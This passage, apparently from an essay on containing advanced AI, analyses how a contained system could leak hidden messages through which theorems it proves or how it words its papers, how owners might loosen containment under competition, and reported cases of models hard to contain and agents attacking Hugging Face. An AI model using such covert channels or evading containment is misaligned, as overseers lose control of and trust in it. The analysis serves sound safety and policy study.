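A hostile system might hide an attack on the checker inside a proof millions of lines long, so the checker needs a container too. That container is easier to design than one that allows a conversation, because only one bit ever has to leave it.

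The system would still have some choice over which theorems to prove. If it could prove all of 4,000 statements and revealed proofs of only 372, its selection could carry about 1,780 bits, enough for a couple of sentences. Someone would have to know how to decode the message, and overseers could reduce the number of bits by asking about fewer statements.

A true answer can also do harm, for instance by revealing that a widely used cipher is weak. But people choose the statements, so they can consider in advance what would follow if each one were true. If they choose carefully, machine-checked theorems come close to being both useful and harmless. Such theorems weaken step 3 of the dilemma from "no use" to "limited use".

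### People still want to read the proof

Knowing that a theorem is true is often only a small part of what mathematicians want. Gonzalez (2026) reports in *OpenAI's mathematical breakthroughs roil the field* that experts have argued AI could be revolutionary for mathematics only if it supplies the proof as well as the answer. Mathematicians hope to learn methods from the proof and use them on other problems.

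A formal proof may not teach its readers much. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen says that the Lean proof of an earlier OpenAI result gave no understanding. The accompanying paper explained routine preliminaries at length but introduced its main idea deep in the text, without comment. Yuen would normally suspect someone who wrote like this of hiding something.

OpenAI has tried to get more people to read its results. Its *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes three manuscripts, published later in October, as "a form of raw research data". The company asked outside experts to organise groups to turn the manuscripts into scientific understanding.

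If a contained system wrote these papers, their text would be ordinary oracle output, and the system would choose thousands of characters per page. The Lean check confirms the theorem but not the explanation, the suggestions for further work or any program the paper recommends running. A trusted, less capable program could rewrite each proof in a standard form before anyone read it. This would remove messages hidden in the wording, though the system would still have chosen the argument.

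The prose can also be wrong. By 10 October, three of the proofs in the first release had been withdrawn and 14 others had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics. Without a formal proof, people have to find such errors by reading, so the system's ability to persuade them matters again.

### What else can people check?

Software is the practical output most like a mathematical proof, because a contained system could supply each program with a proof that it meets its specification. But a proof that a payroll program calculates every salary correctly might not rule out that the program also sends the salaries to a stranger.

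Some claims about software can be checked by testing, without a proof. OpenAI's *Research* page lists an automated system that found 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, validated them and wrote patches. Engineers can check that a flaw exists by testing whether an attack works on an isolated machine. They can repeat the attack to test the patch, but the patch is also new code from an AI, and blocking the attack doesn't show that the patch does nothing else.

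Even when an answer is easy to check, the system may be able to choose among many correct ones. A delivery company can quickly confirm that a timetable breaks none of its rules, but thousands of timetables may pass. Overseers could remove this choice by requiring the first valid timetable in alphabetical order, with a proof that no earlier one is valid. The system could then choose only whether to answer, but such a proof might be very hard to find.

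Medicines take much longer to check. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches Science Blog to Showcase AI-Driven Discoveries* (2026) describes a project in which thousands of AI agents analysed data from millions of mouse brain cells in 32 minutes, producing a set of possible biological mechanisms for scientists to test. Experiments and clinical trials don't require anyone to trust the source of an idea, but they may take years, and they measure only certain effects over a limited period. A trial is a good way to find out that a drug designed in good faith doesn't work, but a weaker defence against one that a superintelligence designed to pass the trial and cause harm ten years later.

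People can check the arithmetic and facts in policy advice, and sometimes try a measure in one town first, but they can't rerun a country's history to compare two tax systems. The advice also rests on judgements about what matters, which checking can't settle, and it usually comes as an argument meant to persuade. A counterfactual oracle could supply some of the forecasts, but people would still have to decide how to act on them.

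Much of AI's present value lies in open-ended help of this kind. OpenAI's *Science at the Frontier*, a study of more than 1,800 scientists, found that 68% had used ChatGPT to develop research ideas. An idea is useful before anyone has shown that it is right, and it influences a scientist as soon as they read it. OpenAI has also built a test of how well AI helps with everyday tasks such as finding childcare, managing money and completing government paperwork. A program could check the sums on a tax form, but not whether a family would be happy with a particular nursery.

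## Whether developers and states would keep containment in place

A container works only while its owner keeps the system inside it. Even if engineers fixed every flaw in the software and overseers accepted only answers they could check, the owner would have to keep using the container while less cautious rivals earned more money or won battles. Advanced AI as a whole would stay contained only if every other owner did the same.

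### Why owners might open the box

The AI risk researcher Kaj Sotala argued in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016) that people would not be safe from advanced AI even if they knew how to confine it, because an AI could gain the power to act on its own without escaping. Its owners might release it deliberately, or it might stay confined and end up making the decisions anyway.

The main reason for a deliberate release is competition. Businesses automate what they can, because machines are often cheaper or better than people. A company that lets an AI run its operations can act faster than one whose managers approve each recommendation. If that company does well, its competitors will want to drop the approvals too. Sotala expects large companies to hesitate, because a malfunction could cost them a great deal, but their hesitation gives start-ups an opportunity to overtake them. Trading firms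 already trust algorithms with enormous sums, although a software fault cost one of them, Knight Capital, $440 million in 2012.

Armed forces have even more reason to value speed. Sotala cites American plans to move operators of robotic weapons from "in the loop", where a person must order each attack, to "on the loop", where a person supervises and can intervene. Some missile defence systems already give their operators only seconds to accept or override the computer's plan. Containment that requires a person to read every output would be too slow for this work.

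Owners could have other motives for releasing an AI. They might believe, rightly or wrongly, that it is safe, or think it wrong to imprison a mind. An owner who is dying or losing a war might release it for a small chance that it would save them. *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (Sotala, 2018) adds crime and terrorism as motives. Most owners may never have such motives, but the more organisations hold a dangerous system, the more likely it is that at least one of them will.

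An AI could also take control without anyone releasing it. Sotala imagines one that officially only advises a company. Its advice has never been wrong, so no employee wants to risk their job by going against it. The container would still be intact and people would still approve every decision, but only as a formality. Approval had already become partly a formality for users of Claude Code, who approved nearly all of its requests.

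Sotala shows that owners would have reasons to loosen containment, but not how often they would do so. That depends partly on how much they would gain by getting ahead of one another.

### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models AI development as a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, set by chance between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team also chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for total safety. The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The model doesn't include containment explicitly, but a team that contained its system loosely would have a low s.

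A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams and ranges from 0, when the team doesn't care who wins, to 1, when it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the first case, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team reduces its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e to the team, so it gains εse/μ. But it would have won one race in n anyway, and those wins are now more dangerous, so it loses ε/n. The gain equals the loss when s = μ/(en). If that number is above 1, the teams choose total safety. Once safety is below that level, doubling the number of teams halves it.

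If everybody knows every team's capability, the most capable team always wins, but the size of its lead limits its safety level. With a lead of Δ over the second team, it chooses a safety level of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. If e = 1 and the lead is 0.2, the safety level is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%.

The formulas give the following chances of disaster when μ is 2:

| What the teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
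|---|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% | 44% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% | 45% |

In these examples, more teams and more enmity both increase the danger. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams are safest when they know nothing about their own or each other's capability. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to catch up, and a leader that knows its rival is close takes risks to stay ahead. However, adding teams can reduce the danger when capability matters much more than risk-taking and teams know only their own capability, because a weak and therefore reckless team is less likely to win.

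Nobody can measure μ or e for real laboratories, so the percentages only illustrate how the factors interact. The information result also assumes that the winner takes everything, which makes even a tiny lead decisive. In later models, public knowledge of capabilities can help, at least while development is early and uncertain. Secrecy would also have the disadvantage that outsiders can't inspect a container they don't know about.

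*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models an AI race with no end point. Two firms continually choose how fast to develop their systems, and each earns more as its own system becomes more capable and less as its rival's does. Once the leading system exceeds a safety threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits permanently. They are more willing to slow down when safety improves faster, when the danger is greater, and when they are more patient. But under some conditions they race forever, which can happen even if safety improves almost as fast as capability possibly could. A firm that slows down alone gains little protection, because its rival can still push the leading system past the threshold.

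Racing also shortens the time available for safety work. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use each generation of systems before the next one replaces it. A laboratory would likewise have half as long to study each contained system.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) puts numbers on the possible benefit of coordination. Its main scenario, which draws on work by the AI Futures Project, assumes that three companies racing at full speed have a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe. It assumes the chance falls to about 40% if independent assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. The paper finds that removing the contest between companies closes most of the gap between racing and coordination in every case it reports.

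### Models that companies keep for themselves

Developers' behaviour in 2026 gives some support to both sides. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that in late February, after Anthropic refused on safety grounds to accept some military uses of its models, the Defense Department cut its use of Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, though it said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns.

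Companies have also held models back even when this put them at some disadvantage. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public in April. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model, while Anthropic said it wouldn't need to pause its own most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. Competition therefore doesn't always stop companies from holding models back. But these delays lasted months, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

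Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that Anthropic, with a stock market listing approaching, announced in September that its new models would intervene 85% less often in medical and biology questions. That could mean looser safeguards, or better ones that stop fewer harmless questions.

Withholding a model from the public doesn't contain it, because the model can still influence the world through everything its developer builds with it. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes an Anthropic system that the company did not plan to release but used "heavily" for coding, agentic work and data generation.

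By November, staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep all future frontier models internal, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). More than two dozen people familiar with the discussions told Mills that many employees no longer believed the strongest unreleased models could be released safely, and that these models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees also feared that executives would put profit before safety.

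OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." It added that its responsibility began in training and covered its own use of models. It also said that it might slow down or hold back even when this was costly. To improve security, it had already delayed the first stage of training for a recent model.

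Mills's sources are anonymous, and the article doesn't establish how widely other employees share their views. But Anthropic identified a weakness in the plan in its reply. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from inside OpenAI, so restricting the public's access wouldn't have stopped them. A company that keeps a model internal also still has a strong reason to give it more freedom, because the company can use it to build the next model faster than its rivals.

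In September a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked the Senate to require independent examination of models before companies deployed them internally or externally. A rule limited to public releases would not cover a model that a company kept for itself.

### Suleyman's argument

Even a company that never opened its container would have contained only its own system. *The Coming Wave*, the 2023 book that Suleyman wrote with Michael Bhaskar, is about containing the technology. In *An excerpt from Mustafa Suleyman’s The Coming Wave* (Rowe, 2025), he defines containment as the power to restrict a technology, or to shut it down if necessary, whether people are still developing it or already using it. The book covers synthetic biology as well as AI, and its main argument has four premises:

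1. Useful technologies become cheaper and spread almost everywhere.
2. If AI and synthetic biology spread without control, they risk causing a catastrophe, through malice or by accident.
3. Control strict enough to rule this out risks creating an oppressive surveillance state.
4. Stopping development would bring stagnation and leave people without tools they need.

The first chapter of Suleyman's book is called "Containment Is Not Possible", and a later one is called "Containment Must Be Possible". He concludes that societies must look for a narrow path between catastrophe and dystopia.

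Porchlight Books' 2024 excerpt from *The Coming Wave* describes the spread of "almost every foundational technology", from pickaxes to planes, as a seemingly immutable law. The Ottoman Empire, for example, tried to restrict printing in Arabic and failed. Nuclear weapons are an important exception. Only nine states have them after eight decades, because they require materials that are hard to make, whereas anybody with a press could print. How far AI can spread therefore depends on what people need to build and run it.

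The second premise can hold even if each group is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Suppose each group with access to a technology has a one-in-a-million chance of causing one each year. With 10,000 such groups, the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is about 1% a year. With a million groups, it is about 63%. Captain Brad Worley of the US Air Force, reviewing *The Coming Wave* for Strategic Studies Quarterly, thinks the book overstates the threat and neglects the possibility that societies will adapt gradually. Adaptation could reduce the risk from each group, but the total risk would still rise if the number of groups grew faster than the risk per group fell.

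The fourth premise is strongest as an objection to halting AI and biotechnology altogether. A ban on superintelligence alone would let people keep the AI they already have, so society would lose less, though economists disagree about how much less.

Bhaskar and Suleyman's summary of *The Coming Wave* divides the narrow path into ten layers. Developers would build safety into their systems, and auditors would check them. Governments would use choke points, such as exports of advanced chips, to buy time. Critics would help build contained technology instead of only commenting on it. Companies would change the incentives that make them race, governments would license and monitor the technology, and treaties would extend the rules across borders. Engineers would adopt a more cautious culture, and popular movements would press for these changes. The tenth layer is making the other nine work together.

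Reviewers mostly accept the aim of Suleyman's containment plan but doubt that it could work. In *AI's Wave*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs object to his call for an Apollo programme for AI safety. They argue that landing on the Moon was an engineering problem, whereas an international safety programme would be more like ending poverty, where people also disagree about what to do. They also ask whether any country or international body could detect and prevent dangerous uncontained AI. Worley considers most of the plan's ten steps unattainable because of their cost and the bureaucracy they would need.

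In *The Coming Wave*, a review for Joint Force Quarterly, Khooshabeh and Underwood (2025) object to Suleyman's reliance on nation-states. No state can contain a technology that almost anyone can use, and states that see each other as rivals have reasons to race. Khooshabeh and Underwood think containment must be international and would require states to give up some sovereignty. Suleyman includes treaties among his ten layers but doesn't explain how to get rivals to sign them. These objections do little to weaken his second premise, since a risk can be serious even if nobody has a workable plan for removing it.

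### Watching everyone

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom explores how much surveillance a dangerous technology might require. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most are white (beneficial), and some are grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. Bostrom leaves open whether this is true but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

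His main example is an alternative history in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments might try to keep the method secret, but other scientists would find it. Governments couldn't remove the materials from circulation either. Threats of punishment would deter most people, but a few would destroy a city whatever happened to them, and even one such person in a million would be too many.

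Bostrom argues that a civilisation would be vulnerable to such a discovery as long as states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing serious crimes, the world cannot reliably solve its most dangerous problems of cooperation, and people have a wide range of motives. He sees little hope of changing everybody's motives, so general protection would require much more effective policing, stronger global governance, or both.

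Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" for the policing. Everyone would wear a device around the neck with cameras and microphones, and AI would analyse the recordings as they arrive. If the wearer did something suspicious, an officer would watch the feed and could send police or a drone. He calculates that if this cost about $140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1% of global output.

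Bostrom does not recommend building the system, and his paper offers no overall judgement of its benefits and dangers. He notes that it could help despots stay in power and make people afraid to hold unusual opinions, and that a captured world government might never let anyone replace it. He still warns against waiting for proof of a threat, because the system would take years to build and a dangerous discovery might leave only days to respond. A state could build the system and leave it switched off, but the next government might switch it on.

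Whether containing AI would require such surveillance depends on who could build a dangerous system. If anyone could build one on a laptop, AI would resemble the bombs made from glass and batteries. If only a few companies and states could, inspectors would need to watch only them. Bostrom gives a similar example from biology, in which a few closely monitored firms would make DNA to order so that individuals would not need their own machines.

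### Watching the chips instead

Advanced AI depends on chips and data centres, which officials can count. Companies train leading models on many thousands of specialised chips, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to print the most advanced ones. The data centres that hold the chips use as much electricity as a town or small city, so they are hard to hide. Governments could record each chip when it leaves the factory, register its buyer and inspect large data centres without putting cameras in people's homes.

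Containment enforced through chip inspections would become less effective as training required fewer chips. Suppose a dangerous system takes 100,000 chips to train today, and better methods halve that number every year. After ten years it would take about 100, which would fit in an ordinary office. Regulators would have to keep lowering the number of chips that triggered an inspection, and the inspections would reach universities, small businesses and eventually private homes. In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest requiring international monitoring for anyone who owns more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024.

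Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy and run the model without undergoing an inspection of training. Running it takes far less hardware than training it did, and nobody can recall the copies. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that the two companies were warning American policymakers about the risks of powerful open-weight models. Researchers and start-ups replied that broad access was essential for competition and science. OpenAI and Anthropic would gain commercially from restrictions on their open competitors, which is a reason to examine their warnings closely, but the difficulty of withdrawing published weights doesn't depend on the companies' motives.

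A state might also run a secret project. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 study that found 72 projects in 37 countries working towards artificial general intelligence, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. The article warns that racing encourages secrecy, and that officials might tolerate a risk of 10% or more of losing control of AI rather than fall behind a rival. Satellites and electricity records could help expose a large hidden data centre, but a government could disguise one as an ordinary military or commercial site.

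Chip monitoring would therefore delay the spread of the technology more reliably than it would contain it permanently. The length of the delay depends on how quickly training gets cheaper, and its value depends on whether people use the time to improve their defences. Bostrom similarly proposes slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, so that the protective ones arrive first.

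### Bills and draft treaties

By early December 2026, Congress had passed none of the main American proposals. The strictest is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. In November the magazine Reason published *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*. The breadth of the precursor list is a difficulty because a law that applied only once superintelligence existed would probably come too late, but one that applied earlier could also prohibit useful systems. Also in November, Casar gave priority to a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

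Three other bills would regulate advanced AI without banning it. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and would set no binding federal safety standards.

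The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, goes furthest towards containment. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could examine models the companies did not plan to release. It would also make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of these measures would take 18 months to start. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the whole race takes no longer than that.

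The US government has acted without waiting for a law. *Trump Administration Asks OpenAI to Stagger Release of New Model*, by Schwartz, Palazzolo and Efrati, reports that the administration intervened in the release of GPT-5.6 over security concerns. In Axios's *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), investors and executives said they wanted clear rules instead of case-by-case decisions. In December a White House body called the SI Force gave leading developers until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors.

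Companies also try to influence the rules. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, criticises a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim considers the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it could make the release of a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is now. If so, even a company that publicly asks for limits may prefer ones that leave it free to compete.

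An American law would not bind a laboratory in China. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, published a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would limit the scale of AI training, track chips and verify their use, and ban research leading towards superintelligence, while keeping current AI applications available. The researchers thought it would have worked technically if states had adopted it then, but warned that new training methods could weaken it. They also acknowledged that states lacked the political will to adopt it, and no such treaty is in force.

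### Who controls the contained system

Containment restricts an AI to effects its overseers allow, but it doesn't restrict what the overseers use the AI for. A company with the only contained superintelligence could ask it how to outperform every competitor, break into a rival's computers or win over a legislature. Containment would not have failed if the AI answered and the company used the advice as it intended.

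Sotala describes a future in which Google follows the advice of a contained strategic AI. The advice makes the company more powerful and then leads it into increasingly questionable actions, until society can no longer stop the company. The outcome would be much the same whether the company or the AI had planned it.

Some researchers think a contained oracle would help only if one careful project had it first. They argue that if several organisations had one for long enough, somebody would eventually ask for something disastrous or let the system out, so the first project would have to use its lead to make the world safe. Everyone else would then have to trust that project with extraordinary power, and might be unable to take that power away if the project abused it.

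*It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) opposes measures that reduce competition or reserve advanced AI for "the blessed few", and would limit restrictions to specific, measurable risks. Its opposition to reducing competition conflicts with a remedy in *Racing to the Precipice*, which is to merge teams so that they no longer need to race. A merger would remove a reason to neglect safety, but also a competitor that could expose or resist the remaining team.

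An international body could run the only advanced AI system, keep it contained, and publish every answer so that no member gained a private advantage. But if the system found a way to break a widely used cipher, publishing the method would give it to criminals too. If the body withheld it, it would have to decide which governments could know.

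## Whether containment leads to stagnation

Premise 4 of the dilemma is that society would lose a great deal by giving up the use of advanced AI, and Suleyman expects a halt to bring stagnation. Stagnation usually means a long period in which income per person hardly grows. Containment could cause large losses without causing stagnation. It might only slow growth, or it might delay or permanently prevent some benefits.

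### Slower, later or never

Suppose income per person grows by 2% a year in a country that keeps its most advanced AI sealed, and would grow by 4% if people used that AI freely. Over 20 years, income rises by about 49% at the slower rate and about 119% at the faster one. Sealing the AI leaves people about a third poorer than they would have been, but much richer than they were at the start.

If the country instead opens the container after ten years and grows at 4% from then on, its income rises by about 80% by year 20. It then reaches each income level about five years later than it would have without the container, but everyone who lives long enough still gets the benefits.

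The loss is permanent if the container never opens and nobody finds another source for what the AI would have supplied, such as a cure for dementia. Even if a country only gets the cure later, the loss is permanent for people who die of dementia before it arrives.

Productivity growth has already slowed in rich countries. In *Understanding AI and Productivity*, Syverson (2026) notes that American output per hour worked grew by about 1.5% a year in the 2010s, roughly half the rate of 1995–2004. Output per hour still rose by about 16% over the decade, but at the earlier rate it would have risen by about a third.

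### How much growth is at stake

AI already affects the American economy, though so far mainly through what companies spend to build it. The economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest in a year, and *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) lists AI investment among the causes. In *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate the effect of the new data centres. He estimated that building them had raised output by only about 0.3%, because most of the equipment is imported, or by about 0.6% including the effect of the accompanying stock market boom. Furman expects roughly the reverse if the AI boom ends, so a sudden halt to AI development could cause a mild downturn.

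The effect of using AI is harder to see. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, four Federal Reserve economists (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) judge that AI has had a small effect on overall productivity, and that the recent improvement in productivity probably began for other reasons. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Imas (2026) reads revised figures from the same year as early signs of a gain. On either view, the economy does not yet depend on AI for most of its growth, and the case that containment would cause large losses rests on forecasts.

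The best-known low forecast comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025). He estimates that AI will raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given quantities of labour and capital, by 0.66% over ten years. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, last updated in November 2026, sets out the calculation as a product of four numbers. Acemoglu assumes that AI can affect tasks making up 20% of the economy, that automating 23% of those is profitable, and that AI cuts their cost by 27%. The fourth number, 53.5%, adjusts for labour's share of the value produced.

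Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel use the same formula with 60%, 50%, 40% and 57%, and get 6.8%. None of their inputs is more than three times Acemoglu's, but multiplying them makes the result ten times his. Acemoglu had not moved towards their estimate by June 2026, when his was roughly 0.55% over the next decade, according to *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

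*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, describes three scenarios rather than making a single forecast. According to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), the American economy in 2030 is 1.6% larger than it would be without AI in the modest scenario, 8.3% larger in the substantial one and 32% larger in the extreme one. Unemployment is also higher in the extreme scenario, at nearly 12%, compared with 4.6% in the substantial one.

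Most economists expect much less than the extreme scenario. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a survey of 69 economists, along with AI experts and skilled forecasters. The economists' median forecast was growth of about 2.5% a year to 2050. They put the chance of very rapid progress at 14%, meaning that by 2030 AI outperforms people at many tasks and can run a company as well as a competent chief executive. Even in that case, they expected growth of only 3.5% a year, with an 80% range of 1% to 7%. Growth of 3.5% would make the economy 25% larger in 2050 than in their main forecast.

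The survey closed in February 2026, before that year's largest advances in AI. But in September, Moll and Imas (2026) still thought growth above 10% was extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, even though they wrote in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* that an explosion in capabilities was already happening. They consider 4–5% a more reasonable baseline. Even that would be fast, since an economy growing at 4.7% doubles in 15 years. They have also bet that American income per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033.

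People who work in AI often expect faster growth. Moll and Imas cite Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has suggested 10–15% a year, and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who has written of 30% or more. Standard growth theory allows such rates. If machines can replace workers throughout the economy, a shortage of workers no longer limits output, and output can keep growing as machines are added. Moll and Imas doubt that all the conditions for such growth will be met. Automation would have to be fast and reach almost every industry, and people would have to keep spending on what machines make instead of on things that remain scarce. AI would also have to automate research, so that technology improved explosively.

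This last condition matters most for containment. If growth depends mainly on how quickly ordinary firms reorganise, build power stations and retrain staff, sealing the most advanced systems would do little to slow it. If explosive growth is possible, it probably requires AI that does research and improves itself, which is what advocates of containment most want to confine. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* likewise says that self-improving AI would probably drive the extreme scenario.

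If containment kept the United States in the substantial scenario instead of the extreme one, output in 2030 would be roughly 18% lower, but still 8.3% higher than without AI.

### What people could keep

A rule that sealed only the most advanced systems would leave many others in use, including specialised ones such as those used in breast screening. In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues published the full results of a Swedish trial in *The Lancet*. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists working without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, though that difference could have been due to chance. Earlier results had shown that AI cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

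Hurricane forecasting has made similar progress. A Google DeepMind model published in *Nature* in August 2026 predicts storms three days ahead about as accurately, on average, as earlier models did two days ahead. According to the meteorologist Michael Lowry, it also beat the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts of storms' paths in the first part of the 2026 season, by up to 30% five days ahead. An extra day of warning gives people more time to evacuate.

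Both systems would be easy to contain. One scores X-ray images and the other predicts a storm's likely path, and people find out within days or years whether the answers were right. Such systems may also need little computing power. GraphCast, an earlier DeepMind weather model, trained for about four weeks on 32 of Google's chips. Together, those chips had roughly the power of eight advanced chips, the threshold above which Yudkowsky and Soares want international monitoring.

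Neither benefit would show up clearly in growth figures. A woman who survives cancer because a radiologist found it early may add little to measured output, and a town that evacuates in time may add nothing. Moll and Imas make the general point that output may not capture all of AI's contribution to welfare. Growth forecasts can therefore understate both what society would lose by giving up AI and what it would keep by giving up only some of it.

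Other benefits seem to need general systems. A system built for one narrow task couldn't replace a research assistant that reads across several sciences, chooses an experiment, writes the software to analyse it and revises the plan when it fails, or an agent that manages a company's computer systems. OpenAI's new theorems also came from general models, although a contained system could supply some theorems through a proof checker. The economists surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute agreed that AI had the most potential to raise output by helping with scientific research, so the benefits that are hardest to get from specialised systems may also be the largest.

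Yet if the limit applied only to more capable systems, today's general systems would remain available, and most people have barely begun to use them. Carollo and colleagues found that most American firms were using AI lightly or not at all. In *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (Michigan Public, 2026), the economist Anton Korinek, who leads Anthropic's work on the economic effects of transformative AI, said that AI which "can do amazing things" has no economic impact if nobody uses it. This applies both to a sealed superintelligence and to an existing model that a hospital has not yet adopted. Growth from wider use could continue for years after a limit on new capabilities took effect.

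### How much risk is growth worth?

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) asks how much risk of human extinction people should accept for faster growth. In Jones's first model, society chooses how many years, T, to run a powerful AI. Each year of use raises consumption at a rate g and carries a chance δ of killing everyone. After T years, consumption per person has grown by a factor of e^(gT), and the probability that humanity has survived is e^(−δT).

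Society should keep running the AI as long as another year of growth (g) is worth more than the risk (δ). To compare them, Jones measures the value of a year of life, v, in years of consumption. In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000, judging by what people pay to reduce their risk of death, and average consumption is about $40,000, so v is about 6. Another year is worthwhile if δ × v is less than g. As people get richer, v rises, because they have more to lose and extra consumption matters less to them. They should stop running the AI when v reaches g/δ.

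How soon that happens depends on γ, which measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls as consumption rises. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing, so wellbeing can grow without limit. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and if γ is 3, a quarter as much. With γ at 2 or 3, wellbeing has an upper limit, however wealthy people become.

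Jones supposes that AI raises growth to 10% a year and carries a 1% annual risk of extinction. People should then stop using AI when v reaches 10. With γ at 1, that takes 40 years, by which time consumption has risen 55-fold and the total risk has reached about one in three. With γ at 2, it takes four and a half years, by which time consumption has risen by 57% and the total risk has reached 4%. If the annual risk is 2%, people should stop when v reaches 5, but v is already 6, so they should never start with either value of γ. Jones made up the two risk figures to show how sensitive the answer is to the risk.

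A second model replaces the yearly risk with a one-time risk of extinction when people adopt the AI. Without the AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people live for 100 years on average. The table gives the highest risk that would be worth accepting.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and lives twice as long | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption and lives twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
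| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2, unlimited wealth would justify a risk of only 7.1% because wellbeing is already near its ceiling. In Jones's units, it is 6 today and can't exceed 7. If the alternative were to stay at 6 forever, jumping straight to 7 would be worth a one-in-seven risk. But ordinary growth would eventually bring people close to 7 anyway, which halves the acceptable risk.

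Longer lives change the answer because the benefit, like the risk, is measured in years of life. The extra years of a person who might live to 200 don't lose their value as quickly as extra money does. So it matters which kind of AI would supply the medicine. If specialised systems had already halved the death rate, Jones's formula with γ at 2 would put the maximum acceptable risk at only about 6% for releasing a superintelligence that brought unlimited wealth but no further gain in lifespan.

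Much economic research uses values of γ above 1, and Jones finds the results at 1 or below unappealing. With γ at exactly 1, people should accept any chance of extinction short of certainty for unlimited consumption. People in the poorest countries could reasonably accept a larger risk than people who are already comfortable, because they would gain much more from extra consumption.

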